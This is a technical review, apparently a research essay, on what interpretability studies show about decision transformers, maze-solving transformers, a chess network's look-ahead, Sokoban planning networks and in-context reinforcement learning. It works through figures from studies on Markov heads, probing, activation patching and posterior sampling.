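Markov heads need not disappear after 11 steps, because successive updates often cancel, but the theorem does not explain why they survived 100,000 steps. The measurements suggest that fine-tuning changed the matrices noticeably. Heads 3 and 4 had entirely positive diagonals before fine-tuning but not afterwards, so at least one diagonal entry in each changed sign. Under the 11-million-step calculation, no entry could have moved by more than 10⁻⁵ in the whole run, so only entries that started within 10⁻⁵ of zero could have changed sign.

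The training method may also have preserved the heads. LaMo freezes the original attention weights and adds only a low-rank correction, although according to an appendix, all of the GPT-2 model's parameters were trained. The finding is limited to one setup, in which three heads met the definition before and after ordinary fine-tuning. A longer run, a higher learning rate or a loss that targets those heads might still change them.

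### What the threshold measures

The choice of r has a separate problem. Zhao and colleagues want a Markov head to give at least half its attention to the latest token. With m and n as the average sizes of the diagonal and off-diagonal entries, they write this as

eᵐ / (eᵐ + (d − 1)eⁿ) ≥ 0.5

where d is the embedding width. This requires m − n ≥ ln(d − 1), and dividing by n gives

r = m/n ≥ 1 + ln(d − 1)/n

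The paper's condition, r > ln(d − 1) + 1, follows only if n = 1. For d = 64, the ratio r must exceed about 5.1, and the paper uses 8 to be safe. With the paper's measured n of about 0.01, the same formula would require a ratio of about 415.

The formula also treats entries of A as attention scores, but each score sums contributions from the whole matrix. It makes a smaller error by using the embedding width instead of the number of tokens in the softmax. This hardly matters here, because with a context of 20 steps the current observation can attend to 59 tokens, and ln 58 = 4.06 is close to ln 63 = 4.14.

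A better estimate uses the scores themselves. For independent vectors whose components have variance 1, a token's average score with itself is d × m, which GPT-2 divides by 8 before the softmax. If n = 0.01 and the ratio is 8, then m = 0.08. With d = 64, the scaled score is 0.64 and the latest token gets about 3% of the attention, compared with 1.7% if all 59 tokens shared it equally. But 64 seems to be the width of a single head. GPT-2 small has 12 such heads and embeddings of 768 numbers, so A should be a 768 by 768 matrix. With d = 768, the scaled score is 7.68 and the latest token gets over 95% of the attention.

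The ratio alone therefore can't determine where a head attends. Dividing every entry of A by ten leaves the ratio at 8 but reduces that 95% to about 4%. A ratio of 8 is useful for finding candidate heads, but the attention maps have to confirm them. The threshold affects the benchmark results only through the choice of which three heads to penalise.

### Pretraining without language

Markov heads may account for only part of pretraining's effect, even if they help on locomotion. Takagi's one-step models had no earlier timesteps in their context, yet GPT-2 weights changed the Hopper score by 84 points. Favoring the current timestep over earlier ones can't explain that difference, although a Markov head could still affect how much the model relies on the observation relative to the return-to-go.

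Takagi also inserted single GPT-2 blocks into an otherwise randomly initialised network. On Hopper, any block except the second sped up learning, and prediction errors fell fastest with blocks from the middle of the network. Zhao and colleagues located their Markov heads in the first layer, so the other blocks must have contributed something else, unless they also contain Markov heads. Attention to recent tokens is not sufficient either. In the attention maps that Reid and colleagues published, the image-pretrained network puts more weight on recent tokens than GPT-2 does, but it failed. Takagi attributes part of that failure to very large gradients, which the training code clipped to a fixed size.

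*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports the results that are hardest to reconcile with any explanation based on language. It replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a random Markov chain, which has 100 meaningless symbols and chooses each one based only on the one before. Pretraining on these sequences raised the decision transformer's average score from 67.7 without pretraining to 73.6, compared with 69.9 for Wikipedia. It also took a quarter as many pretraining updates as Wikipedia did. Making each symbol depend on the previous five lowered the average slightly, to 71.8. Even symbols drawn independently at random, which contain no sequential pattern, did better than Wikipedia.

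Pretraining on a one-step chain might teach a network to attend to the latest token, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' account, but doing so doesn't help predict independent symbols. Similar pretraining also improved Conservative Q-Learning, whose networks are MLPs without attention heads. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting with pretrained weights, whatever the pretraining data. Nobody appears to have checked whether the models pretrained on synthetic data contain Markov heads.

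Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that LaMo performed better with better language pretraining, comparing it with shorter pretraining, pretraining on shuffled text, and random weights. The two findings may be compatible. Fine-tuning can barely change LaMo's pretrained weights, so what the model learned in pretraining should matter more than it would in a network whose weights can change freely.

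### How much history does a policy need?

On the standard locomotion tasks, these policies seem to need very little context. A decision transformer with a one-step context is close to an ordinary network that reads a requested return and an observation. In Takagi's table, it matches the 20-step version on HalfCheetah and nearly matches it on Walker2d, even when trained from random weights. More history doesn't help either. When Reid and colleagues extended the context from 20 steps to 60, the average score on the medium datasets went from 61.4 to 61.2 for the decision transformer and from 67.7 to 67.3 for their model pretrained on Wikipedia.

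Decision ConvFormer, a model by Kim and colleagues, replaces attention with convolution, which mixes nearby tokens using learned weights, so it can't retrieve one particular moment from far back. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it has the best locomotion average and the worst results in the two larger mazes.

Decision transformers can also outperform other methods when they have no memory of earlier steps. Bhargava and colleagues tested them on simulated robot arms with a context of one step. With machine-generated data and frequent rewards, the decision transformer succeeded in 89.6% of attempts on average over two tasks, compared with 57.2% for behaviour cloning and 35.2% for Conservative Q-Learning. This advantage must come from the return label, the architecture or the training method.

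Mazes seem to be different, since Zhao and colleagues' mixture-of-attention model does benefit from history there. When its context grew from 10 steps to 50, its time in the large maze fell from 236.3 steps to 203.0, while its Hopper score stayed about the same. But Conservative Q-Learning, which normally uses only the current observation, was the fastest method in both larger mazes. If all the recordings for a maze come from one fixed layout, a network can store the walls in its weights and choose a direction from the point's position and goal alone. History may help the transformer in another way, such as by indicating which of several recorded routes it is following.

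The same caution applies to Pong, where Chen and colleagues saw the score collapse when they cut the context to one step. Takagi's randomly initialised network collapsed in the same way on Hopper, although the GPT-2 version learned a good policy from the same input. A low score with a short context can mean that the policy needed information from the history, or only that the network was harder to train without the history.

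## Do these models hold a map of their world, and do they search it?

Suppose an agent correctly turns left at a fork in a maze. It may be using a stored response, meaning that training linked inputs like this one to "left". It may instead be using a world model, here an internal map of which squares connect, and a learned rule for getting the next step from the map. Or it may be searching, which means comparing possible routes internally before choosing one.

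In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as any sequence of future actions. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A network can therefore represent a plan without having searched for it, just as a person can follow a memorised route.

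Good play can't separate these explanations because all three can produce the same action. MemoryDT makes only one real decision per episode, so a handful of stored cases would be enough. Testing on new mazes rules out memorised mazes, but a rule of thumb such as "take the open square nearest the target" also works in many mazes that were not in the training data. The explanations differ in what should happen when researchers edit the network:

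| Source of the action | What the network contains | Expected result of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored response | links from input patterns to actions | no map to edit, so no sensible change of route |
| World model and learned rule | a representation of walls and openings | adding an opening sends the agent through it |
| Search | several candidate routes and a score for each | raising a losing route's score makes it win |

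Negative results are weak evidence here. A researcher who finds no map, or no competing routes, may have looked in the wrong place.

### Reading a whole maze from one token

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each training example lists the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then the start and the target, then the shortest path, square by square. They call this an offline reinforcement-learning task, but it is closest to behaviour cloning of a perfect solver, since the text contains no rewards or return labels. The model gets the whole layout at once, and no environment stops it from writing a step through a wall.

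They studied two models closely. The smaller one, "hallway", has about 1.2 million parameters and trained only on mazes without forks. The larger one, "jirpy", has about 9.6 million and trained on mazes with forks. These are their results on new 6 by 6 mazes with forks:

| Share of written paths that… | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| match the shortest path exactly | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| never cross a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
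| end at the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |

Hallway reaches the target almost as often as jirpy, but it mostly gets there by going through walls.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a map in the residual stream at a single token, the marker that opens the path. By then the model has read the entire maze. For each side of every square, they trained a linear probe to predict whether there is a wall. For jirpy, the probes worked best on the second layer, with an average accuracy above 90%. Guessing "wall" on the outer edge and "open" everywhere else would be right about 65% of the time in a 6 by 6 maze without loops, but the probes beat that by enough that this one vector seems to contain most of the layout.

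The probes found no clear map in hallway, but one of its attention heads attends from the current square mainly to squares one legal step away. A network can apparently follow corridors by looking up neighbouring squares in its input, without first assembling a map in one place. Across a wider set of models, some performed well without a map that the probes could read, though the very best had one. In jirpy, the map became readable at about the time in training when performance improved most sharply. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the model uses the map.

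Ivanitskiy and colleagues reported no interventions. Spies and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, later wrote in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that earlier attempts to edit the map with linear probes had failed.

### Switching a connection on and off

Spies and colleagues trained new models on similar text and chose two, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan uses a separate learned vector for every position in the text, whereas Terry uses rotary embeddings, which encode relative positions inside the attention calculation. Stan solved 96.6% of test mazes and Terry 94.3%.

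In the text, a connection takes four tokens:

(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ;

The models start building the map at the semicolon. Some first-layer heads attend from there to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two squares just named, and their OV weights copy information about those squares into the semicolon's residual stream. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, as do all four of Terry's. In Stan, one of these heads specialises in "even" squares and two in "odd" ones. Even and odd squares alternate like the colours of a chessboard, so every connection joins an even square to an odd one.

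Next, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the first layer. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions didn't change the models' behaviour, so the reconstructions kept most of what the models used. They then had to identify which features represented which connections. Comparing mazes with and without a given connection worked only sometimes, because adding a connection can also change the solution, which changes the features related to the path.

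They then used decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each connection, they trained a tree on 10,000 examples to predict from the features at the semicolon whether that connection was present. The features the tree uses are the ones that carry the information. In Terry, one feature was nearly always enough. In Stan, the tree needed two, a generic feature that appears for all connections and another specific to that connection.

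The analyses of the heads and the autoencoder gave consistent results. The directions that Stan's heads write closely matched the autoencoder's directions, but only after Spies and colleagues subtracted some of the generic feature, choosing the amount that maximised the match. In a second test, which did not depend on that choice, they replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over mazes that lacked the connection. The corresponding feature changed most for the heads that specialise in those squares. For Terry, the effects were real, but it was hard to tell how the work was divided among the heads.

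Finally, they edited the map while the models ran. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample, and did so at every semicolon because a connection that isn't in the text has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for the opening between (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry's output path went through an opening the text never mentioned.

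Over 200 examples per connection, adding worked better than removing. For Stan, adding a connection produced the right change of path in 35% of cases, and removing one never did. But Stan's failures at removal aren't evidence about its map, because those tests start from mazes with more connections than the training text contained, and Stan can't handle longer inputs even without edits. Only Terry's results therefore support a difference between adding and removing. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Alternatively, later layers may recover a connection whose feature is zero, because the text still names the two squares.

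As the 35% shows, Stan sometimes solved mazes when an extra connection was added through a feature, but it failed when the connection was in the text. The part of the network that reads the map can evidently handle more connections than the part that reads the text.

Stan's pair of features may also explain the earlier failures with probes. A probe supplies a single direction, so pushing along it would change both the generic feature and the specific one. Location could also matter, because Ivanitskiy and colleagues read the map at the start of the path, where later layers may already have taken the information they use from the semicolons.

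### From the map to the route

The edits are good evidence for a world model, at least in Terry, but they don't show how the model picks the route. Terry's training mazes have no loops, so exactly one path connects any two squares, and the model never has to compare routes. It only has to find the branch that contains the target. It could do that by following each branch in turn, which would be a form of search. It could also trace back from the target or eliminate dead ends until one corridor is left, and neither method requires scoring alternatives.

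In the earlier results, jirpy's first step away from the start was correct 86.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a randomly chosen later step. Since 82.4% of its paths were entirely correct, a path that began correctly was completed without error about 95% of the time. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the first choice, when every branch is still open. Its success rate was roughly the same for short and long paths. A search that moved one square per layer would run out of layers on long paths, so jirpy probably doesn't work that way, though it could still extend many partial paths at once.

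A study of a simpler problem shows how a model might find a path without searching. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output shortest paths through networks of up to 10 points. The models' internal representations resembled a spectral embedding, which gives each link coordinates computed from the whole network's pattern of connections. From this, they derived an algorithm that computes the embedding, then finds short paths by repeatedly taking the step that looks best in that space. It is unknown whether Stan or Terry does something similar on a larger maze.

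(A transformer can also plan from memory in an unfamiliar maze, and *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that one such model marks the remembered steps that lie on the way to the reward.)

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search run by ordinary code. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single forward pass.

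To get positions that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, the researchers kept only puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. That left about 22,500 puzzles, each with a known best line of play in which the network makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should influence its choice of first move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the strong network's choice but barely affected the weak one's, then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's landing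 square, the most influential square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. Setting the single attention weight that connects these squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. A probe could also read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a randomly initialised network.

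This is stronger evidence than the probe alone could give, because interfering with a future move changes the present one. However, it concerns only one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network processes alternative sequences and information up to seven moves ahead, depending heavily on the position. Under the definition used here, search requires not only considering alternatives but also evaluating each one and choosing based on those evaluations.

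Even genuine look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Patching, ablation and probing gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, so the look-ahead was still working, but the last layers overrode it, usually in favour of a quieter move.

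Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to favor safety. When they steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same edit raised its score on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. They don't know how the network implements this preference, but the edit shows that a researcher could correctly identify a look-ahead mechanism and still predict the wrong move.

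### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network researchers have studied most is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose memory is laid out like the board, with several numbers for every square. It updates that memory several times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Together, the probes' predictions form paths across the board that grow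 forward from boxes and backward from targets, sometimes several at once. The paths get more accurate if the agent has to wait a few steps before moving.

To test whether the paths guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction along the short route and a movement direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size produced these detours in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

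On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a similar probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their edits redirected the box as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if getting it to move in any one of three alternative directions counted as success. They were confident that the network represents a plan. They also concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search, because they had not found two plans represented at once or a value attached to each.

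But Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the plan can be read without a probe. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 mark paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the gap.

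Because the plan is visible in single channels, they could read much of the planning procedure from the weights:

1. The first layers mark short path segments next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend each segment by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target, and prefer straight lines to turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
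4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the team removed the connections responsible for step 4, both stayed active. They also found the extension and suppression weights in four other networks trained from different starting points. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 helped a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 level.

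This comes close to the definition of search, since candidate routes coexist and compete. But the evaluation is rudimentary. Each step reduces the agent's reward, yet the values in the path channels don't fall as the route gets longer. Selection depends more on which route connects box and target first, usually a short one, than on a comparison of predicted returns.

### Whose decisions are in the training data?

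The Sokoban agents learned by acting. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million steps of its own play, so any computation that helped it solve more levels could earn it more reward. An offline-RL sequence model only has to predict the actions in recorded play. If the recorded player's good moves are easy to predict from the current view, the model can reach a low loss by learning which action goes with each view, and nothing in training favours planning.

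Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) noticed that the Sokoban agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. The detour gives the network time to compute. A transformer trained on recordings of this agent could learn to walk in circles without using the extra steps to plan, because training would reward it for predicting the circles either way.

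Like the decision transformer, the chess network learned from recorded data. According to Jenner and colleagues, it was trained by supervised learning on search results that an earlier network had produced, not by playing with its own search. Learning from a record therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from learning to look ahead. But this record was unusually informative. For each position, the target was the share of a tree search spent on each legal move, after the search had examined many continuations. MemoryDT had only one recorded action per step, usually from the noisy player.

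Architecture may also matter. The DRC applies the same weights repeatedly and carries an unfinished plan from one move to the next. A transformer computes each action with a fixed number of layers (three in MemoryDT). It can attend to results from earlier steps, so it could in principle continue a plan, but it has to learn to retrieve that plan.

The return label adds a requirement that chess and Sokoban don't have. A decision transformer that searched properly would look for actions that lead to the requested return, even a mediocre one. Joseph's Dynamic Obstacles agent tended to overshoot such requests. This is behavioural evidence against this kind of search, but only in one very small model for which learning to search had little benefit. Training a transformer on recordings of the DRC and then looking for the same competing paths would be a more direct comparison, and would help distinguish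 the effect of the task from that of learning from recordings.

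## Does a transformer pretrained on many tasks run a learning algorithm of its own?

Models trained for in-context reinforcement learning improve from one episode to the next even though their weights stay fixed, so some procedure inside the forward pass must turn past experience into better choices.

Claims that a transformer runs a learning algorithm come in three strengths. A proof may show that some setting of the transformer's weights would carry out a known algorithm. An analysis of the loss may show that a transformer that fit its training data perfectly would behave like the algorithm. Only examining a particular network after training can establish that it uses the algorithm.

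### Two targets for the same history

The simplest test case is a bandit, a row of slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. In a two-armed example, there are two equally common types of machine. In one, the left arm pays 80% of the time and the right arm 20%, and in the other the odds are reversed. The history so far is one pull of the left arm, which paid.

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to predict a recorded learning algorithm's next action. For their bandit experiment, Laskin and colleagues recorded an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, which favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. UCB normally tries every arm once before comparing them, so it would pull the untried right-hand arm next, and the transformer learns to predict "right".

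The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) has a different target, the arm that is actually best on this machine. Among training machines with this history, the left arm is best in

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

of cases. The model gets the lowest loss by giving "left" a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.2. No training label ever tells it to explore, but if a program samples from those probabilities, it will try the right arm one time in five. On bandits with five arms, Lee and colleagues found that sampling in this way did about as well as UCB.

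Both kinds of model learn from their context in ways that memorised answers can't easily explain. Laskin and colleagues trained a model on ten-armed bandits where the odd-numbered arms gave the highest reward 95% of the time, then tested it on bandits where the even-numbered arms did. It still learned nearly as well as UCB. In a gridworld, some learning appeared with a context of about one episode, but near-optimal learning required two to four. When trained only on expert play, the same transformer mostly failed to learn.

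The distilled algorithm can also differ from the recorded one. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the recordings, the transformer learned a new task in fewer episodes than the original learner needed, presumably because performance improved more from one episode to the next in its training data.

### Three candidates and a test for each

| Candidate | How it chooses | Test |
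|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | by estimated values, corrected after every step | Can a probe read the current state's value even far from the reward, and does the choice depend on it? |
| Model-based planning | by finding a route through remembered transitions | Does hiding the transitions between the agent and the goal change the choice? |
| Posterior sampling | by drawing one task that fits the history and taking its best action | Do histories with the same evidence give the same action probabilities? |

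Temporal-difference learning is model-free, which means it never predicts the next state. It compares its estimate for a state, V(s), with the reward r it then received plus the estimate for the following state, V(s′):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The algorithm then moves V(s) a small way in the direction of the error δ.

Posterior sampling on bandits is called Thompson sampling. In the two-armed example, 80% of its draws would be machines whose left arm is best, so it would pull the left arm with probability 0.8, the same as the ideal output of a DPT.

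### What the training target implies

Lee and colleagues prove that any DPT that fits its pretraining distribution exactly chooses actions with the same probabilities as posterior sampling. For tasks with several steps, the proof requires a modified training method in which the model also receives the states and actions since the start of the episode. This is because posterior sampling draws one task and acts on it for a whole episode, whereas an ordinary DPT in effect draws a new task at every step. Lee and colleagues did not use this modification in the DPTs they tested on multi-step tasks, so the theorem applies to those models only approximately.

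Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, describe algorithm distillation and DPT training in one framework, where one algorithm collects the histories and an expert labels them with actions. A model that fits these labels well will imitate the expert's average choice given the history so far. In algorithm distillation the expert is the recorded learner, so the model will perform poorly if that learner did. A DPT will imitate Thompson sampling, even if the algorithm that collected the data performed badly.

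Their bound on the difference in total reward between the trained model and its target is

c T² √R × (√(log(N T/δ₀) / n) + √ε)

where c is a constant, T is the length of a history, n is the number of training histories, N measures the size of the model class and δ₀ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The term ε is the error of the best available weights, so the bound assumes that suitable weights exist. R measures the mismatch between the target algorithm and the one that collected the data.

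For algorithm distillation R is 1, but for a DPT it can be very large. If the data come from uniformly random pulls of five arms and the target algorithm has settled on one arm, each further step multiplies R by five, so ten steps multiply the number of histories needed by almost ten million. The theorem gives the direction in which training pushes a model, but little assurance about one trained on a realistic amount of such data.

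### What the weights could do

Lin and colleagues also construct weights that carry out known algorithms. One construction approximates a UCB algorithm for linear bandits, where each arm's average payoff is a weighted sum of known features, and another approximates Thompson sampling. A third reproduces a slightly softened version of UCB-VI, which plans with estimated transition probabilities and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It uses 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps, or 38 layers for 15 steps, though a more efficient construction might work with a smaller network. The constructions replace the softmax in attention with a simpler function.

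A single attention layer can do one step of value learning, as Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show for SARSA, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of state-action pairs. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s, a). Each input token holds one step's features φᵢ, the discounted features of the next step, and the reward. A final token holds the current weights w. The construction divides the work as follows:

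1. The QK part scores each step from the final token. With the right weights, the score is exactly the error δᵢ.
2. The OV part writes that step's features φᵢ, multiplied by a learning rate α.
3. The layer averages the results over n steps and adds them to w, which gives the SARSA update, w + (α/n) Σ δᵢφᵢ.

For example, suppose the current estimate is 0.5, the next one is 0.8, the reward is 0 and γ is 0.9. The attention score is 0 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. If each state-action pair has its own feature and α is 0.2, this step raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.544.

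Liang and Lai use linear attention, which has no softmax, because the error can be negative and softmax attention weights cannot. The same limit probably explains why one softmax head failed to match SARSA in their experiments, while two heads with ReLU attention, which could handle positive and negative errors separately, did match it.

Liang and Lai also prove that training converges to these weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. After training on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions, the relevant weights matched the construction with a cosine similarity of 1.000. The trained network was therefore found to carry out SARSA, but only because its training target was the SARSA update. An outside program computed that target, stored w, chose the actions and collected new experience. The result doesn't show that a network would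 learn the same solution in algorithm distillation, where it has to predict actions from raw histories and keep any value estimates in its activations.

They also built a version for actor-critic, a method that learns a policy alongside the values. The input to this version included a precomputed quantity that the update uses to change the policy. When they supplied raw features instead, the trained network no longer recovered the exact update.

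### Memories that store more than what happened

In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan examined trained DPTs with three layers and four heads per layer. Each memory token holds one complete transition (state, action, next state and reward), and the final token is a query containing the agent's current state. The query can attend to the memory tokens but not the reverse, so the computations at the memory tokens don't depend on the agent's current state.

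They used two kinds of task:

| | Gridworld | Tree maze |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 by 5 room without inner walls | binary tree with seven levels |
| Goal | hidden, on any square | hidden, at the end of a branch |
| Actions | four directions, or stay | parent, left child, right child, or stay |
| Longest training context | 200 steps | 800 steps |
| New at test time | goal square and appearance of the states | full tree with 127 states, and appearance of the states |

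The model receives each state as ten random numbers, redrawn for every task, so it cannot recognise a square from an earlier task and has to infer the layout from a recorded random walk. The gridworld model performed close to its best once its context included a single visit to the goal. Q-learning, a standard value-based method, did worse even when trained to convergence on the same experience. As Fang and Rajan acknowledge, that comparison mostly shows the benefit of pretraining on similar tasks.

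The query token's activations show no spatial order with one step of context, but with 250 steps their main directions of variation reproduce the grid. The same square also gets similar activations in different tasks, even though its ten input numbers differ. The loss does not explicitly require either result. Nearby states have correlated inputs, which helps produce the spatial order, but the activations match the true layout more closely than the raw inputs do. In the tree maze, the activations capture the main branches and distinguish the root and branch ends more clearly than the states in between.

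Fang and Rajan also tested whether the model represents values. In the gridworld, a linear probe could read the value of the current state quite accurately, but it was even more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal. The agent can't move diagonally, so a square three columns and three rows from the goal is six moves away, but only 4.2 squares away in a straight line. A value function should reflect the six moves, so the probe was probably reading position on the map. In the tree maze, the probe was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide an agent that may be 12 steps away.

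To test for planning, Fang and Rajan used gradients to estimate how much each memory influenced the chosen action. Memories near the agent and near the goal mattered, while those in between had little or no influence. They then blocked the query's attention to every memory of a given state, one layer at a time. Blocking the states in the middle of the route didn't harm the decision in either task.

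They conclude from these results that the model uses neither standard model-free nor standard model-based methods. The conclusion about planning depends on when planning would happen, because blocking the query's attention can reveal a route computed at the moment of choice, but not one already computed among the memory tokens.

In the gridworld, Fang and Rajan suggest that the memories first combine neighbouring transitions into a shared set of coordinates. In the second layer, the query compares its position with the goal's to get the angle between them, and the model moves in roughly that direction. Probes can read both position and angle by that layer, and blocking memories near the agent or the goal hurts performance only there. Heading toward the goal would explain why the model took the shortest route in over 60% of tests where its context showed only a roundabout one. This rule always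 works in a room without inner walls, so training never required anything more elaborate. Adding a wall would show whether the model has any other strategy.

The tree maze needs a different method. Only six of the 127 states call for a move to a child, namely those on the path from the root to the goal. Everywhere else except at the goal itself, the agent should go to the parent. Fang and Rajan's proposed algorithm is:

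1. Starting from the goal, memory tokens work backward and tag the transitions that lie on this path.
2. The query looks for tagged memories that involve the current state. If it finds none, the agent goes to the parent.
3. If it finds one, it reads the correct child from it.

Suppose the path goes through state A to its right child B, and the recorded walk once went from B up to A. A probe can decode two additional facts from the memory token for that transition: the transition is on the path, and the action reversing it is "right child". An agent at A can retrieve this token and turn right, even though the recorded walk went the other way.

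Fang and Rajan got the best evidence by restricting what the query could attend to in the last layer. Its output on the path was unaffected when it could attend only to memories of the current state, or only to tagged memories, whether these pointed toward the goal or away from it. The output got worse when the query could attend only to memories that weren't on the path. Tags midway along the path become readable last, which makes sense because they depend on the most transitions.

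These interventions changed which memories the query could use, but not what the memories contained. A more direct test would be to erase the tag from one memory, or add it to a memory off the path, and see whether the agent turns. Fang and Rajan offer both algorithms as hypotheses. They analysed the best of several training runs for each task, although influence was also concentrated near the agent and the goal in a six-layer tree-maze model.

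If the account is right, the tree-maze model does something close to planning in advance. Like some textbook model-based methods, it works backward from the reward through known transitions before the agent's position matters. It uses a yes-or-no tag instead of a numerical value and stores the result in the record of each experience. The model doesn't search, because it has no alternative routes to score, as in the loop-free mazes that Terry solved.

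### Does a trained DPT sample from a posterior?

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether trained models behave as Lee and colleagues' theorem predicts. They used only bandits and checked two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

The first property is that action probabilities depend only on the evidence in the history. In the two-armed example, "left paid, then left failed" and "left failed, then left paid" both leave the chances at 50:50. For ordinary bandits, the evidence is the number of pulls and the total payoff of each arm. Chen, Du and colleagues sorted the history by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with different ones that had the same average, and compared the model's action probabilities before and after. Over 5,000 bandits per test, the DPT's average probabilities changed significantly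 in every setting, with a largest p-value of about 0.0002.

The second property is that a posterior sampler expects its next observation to leave its beliefs unchanged on average. After the left arm has given one reward, the probability of "left" is 0.8. If the agent pulls left again, it should expect a reward with probability 0.68. A reward would raise the probability of "left" to 0.94 and a failure would lower it to 0.5, so the average is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8. Testing this requires a model that can predict its own future rewards, which a DPT can't. Chen, Du and colleagues therefore trained two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in recordings of a competent learner. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80.

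The DPT′ result may partly reflect its training target. DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best arm, which tends to be higher than the reward of an arm that might be best. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward 50% of the time, while another has a 0.3 probability of being an arm that gives a reward 80% of the time and otherwise gives one 20% of the time. A perfect Bayesian would choose the uncertain arm with probability 0.3. If it imagined one more pull and drew the reward as if the chosen arm were the best one, that probability would rise to 0.37 on average, and it would fail the test. GDPT's failures are better evidence because it learns from the rewards that actually followed each action.

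The tests measure how certain it is that a deviation exists, not how large it is. If sorting the history shifted one action's probability by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, 5,000 comparisons would give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. Sorted histories are also very unusual inputs, since a real bandit almost never produces rewards in ascending order. But a DPT made insensitive to order still failed when the rewards were replaced.

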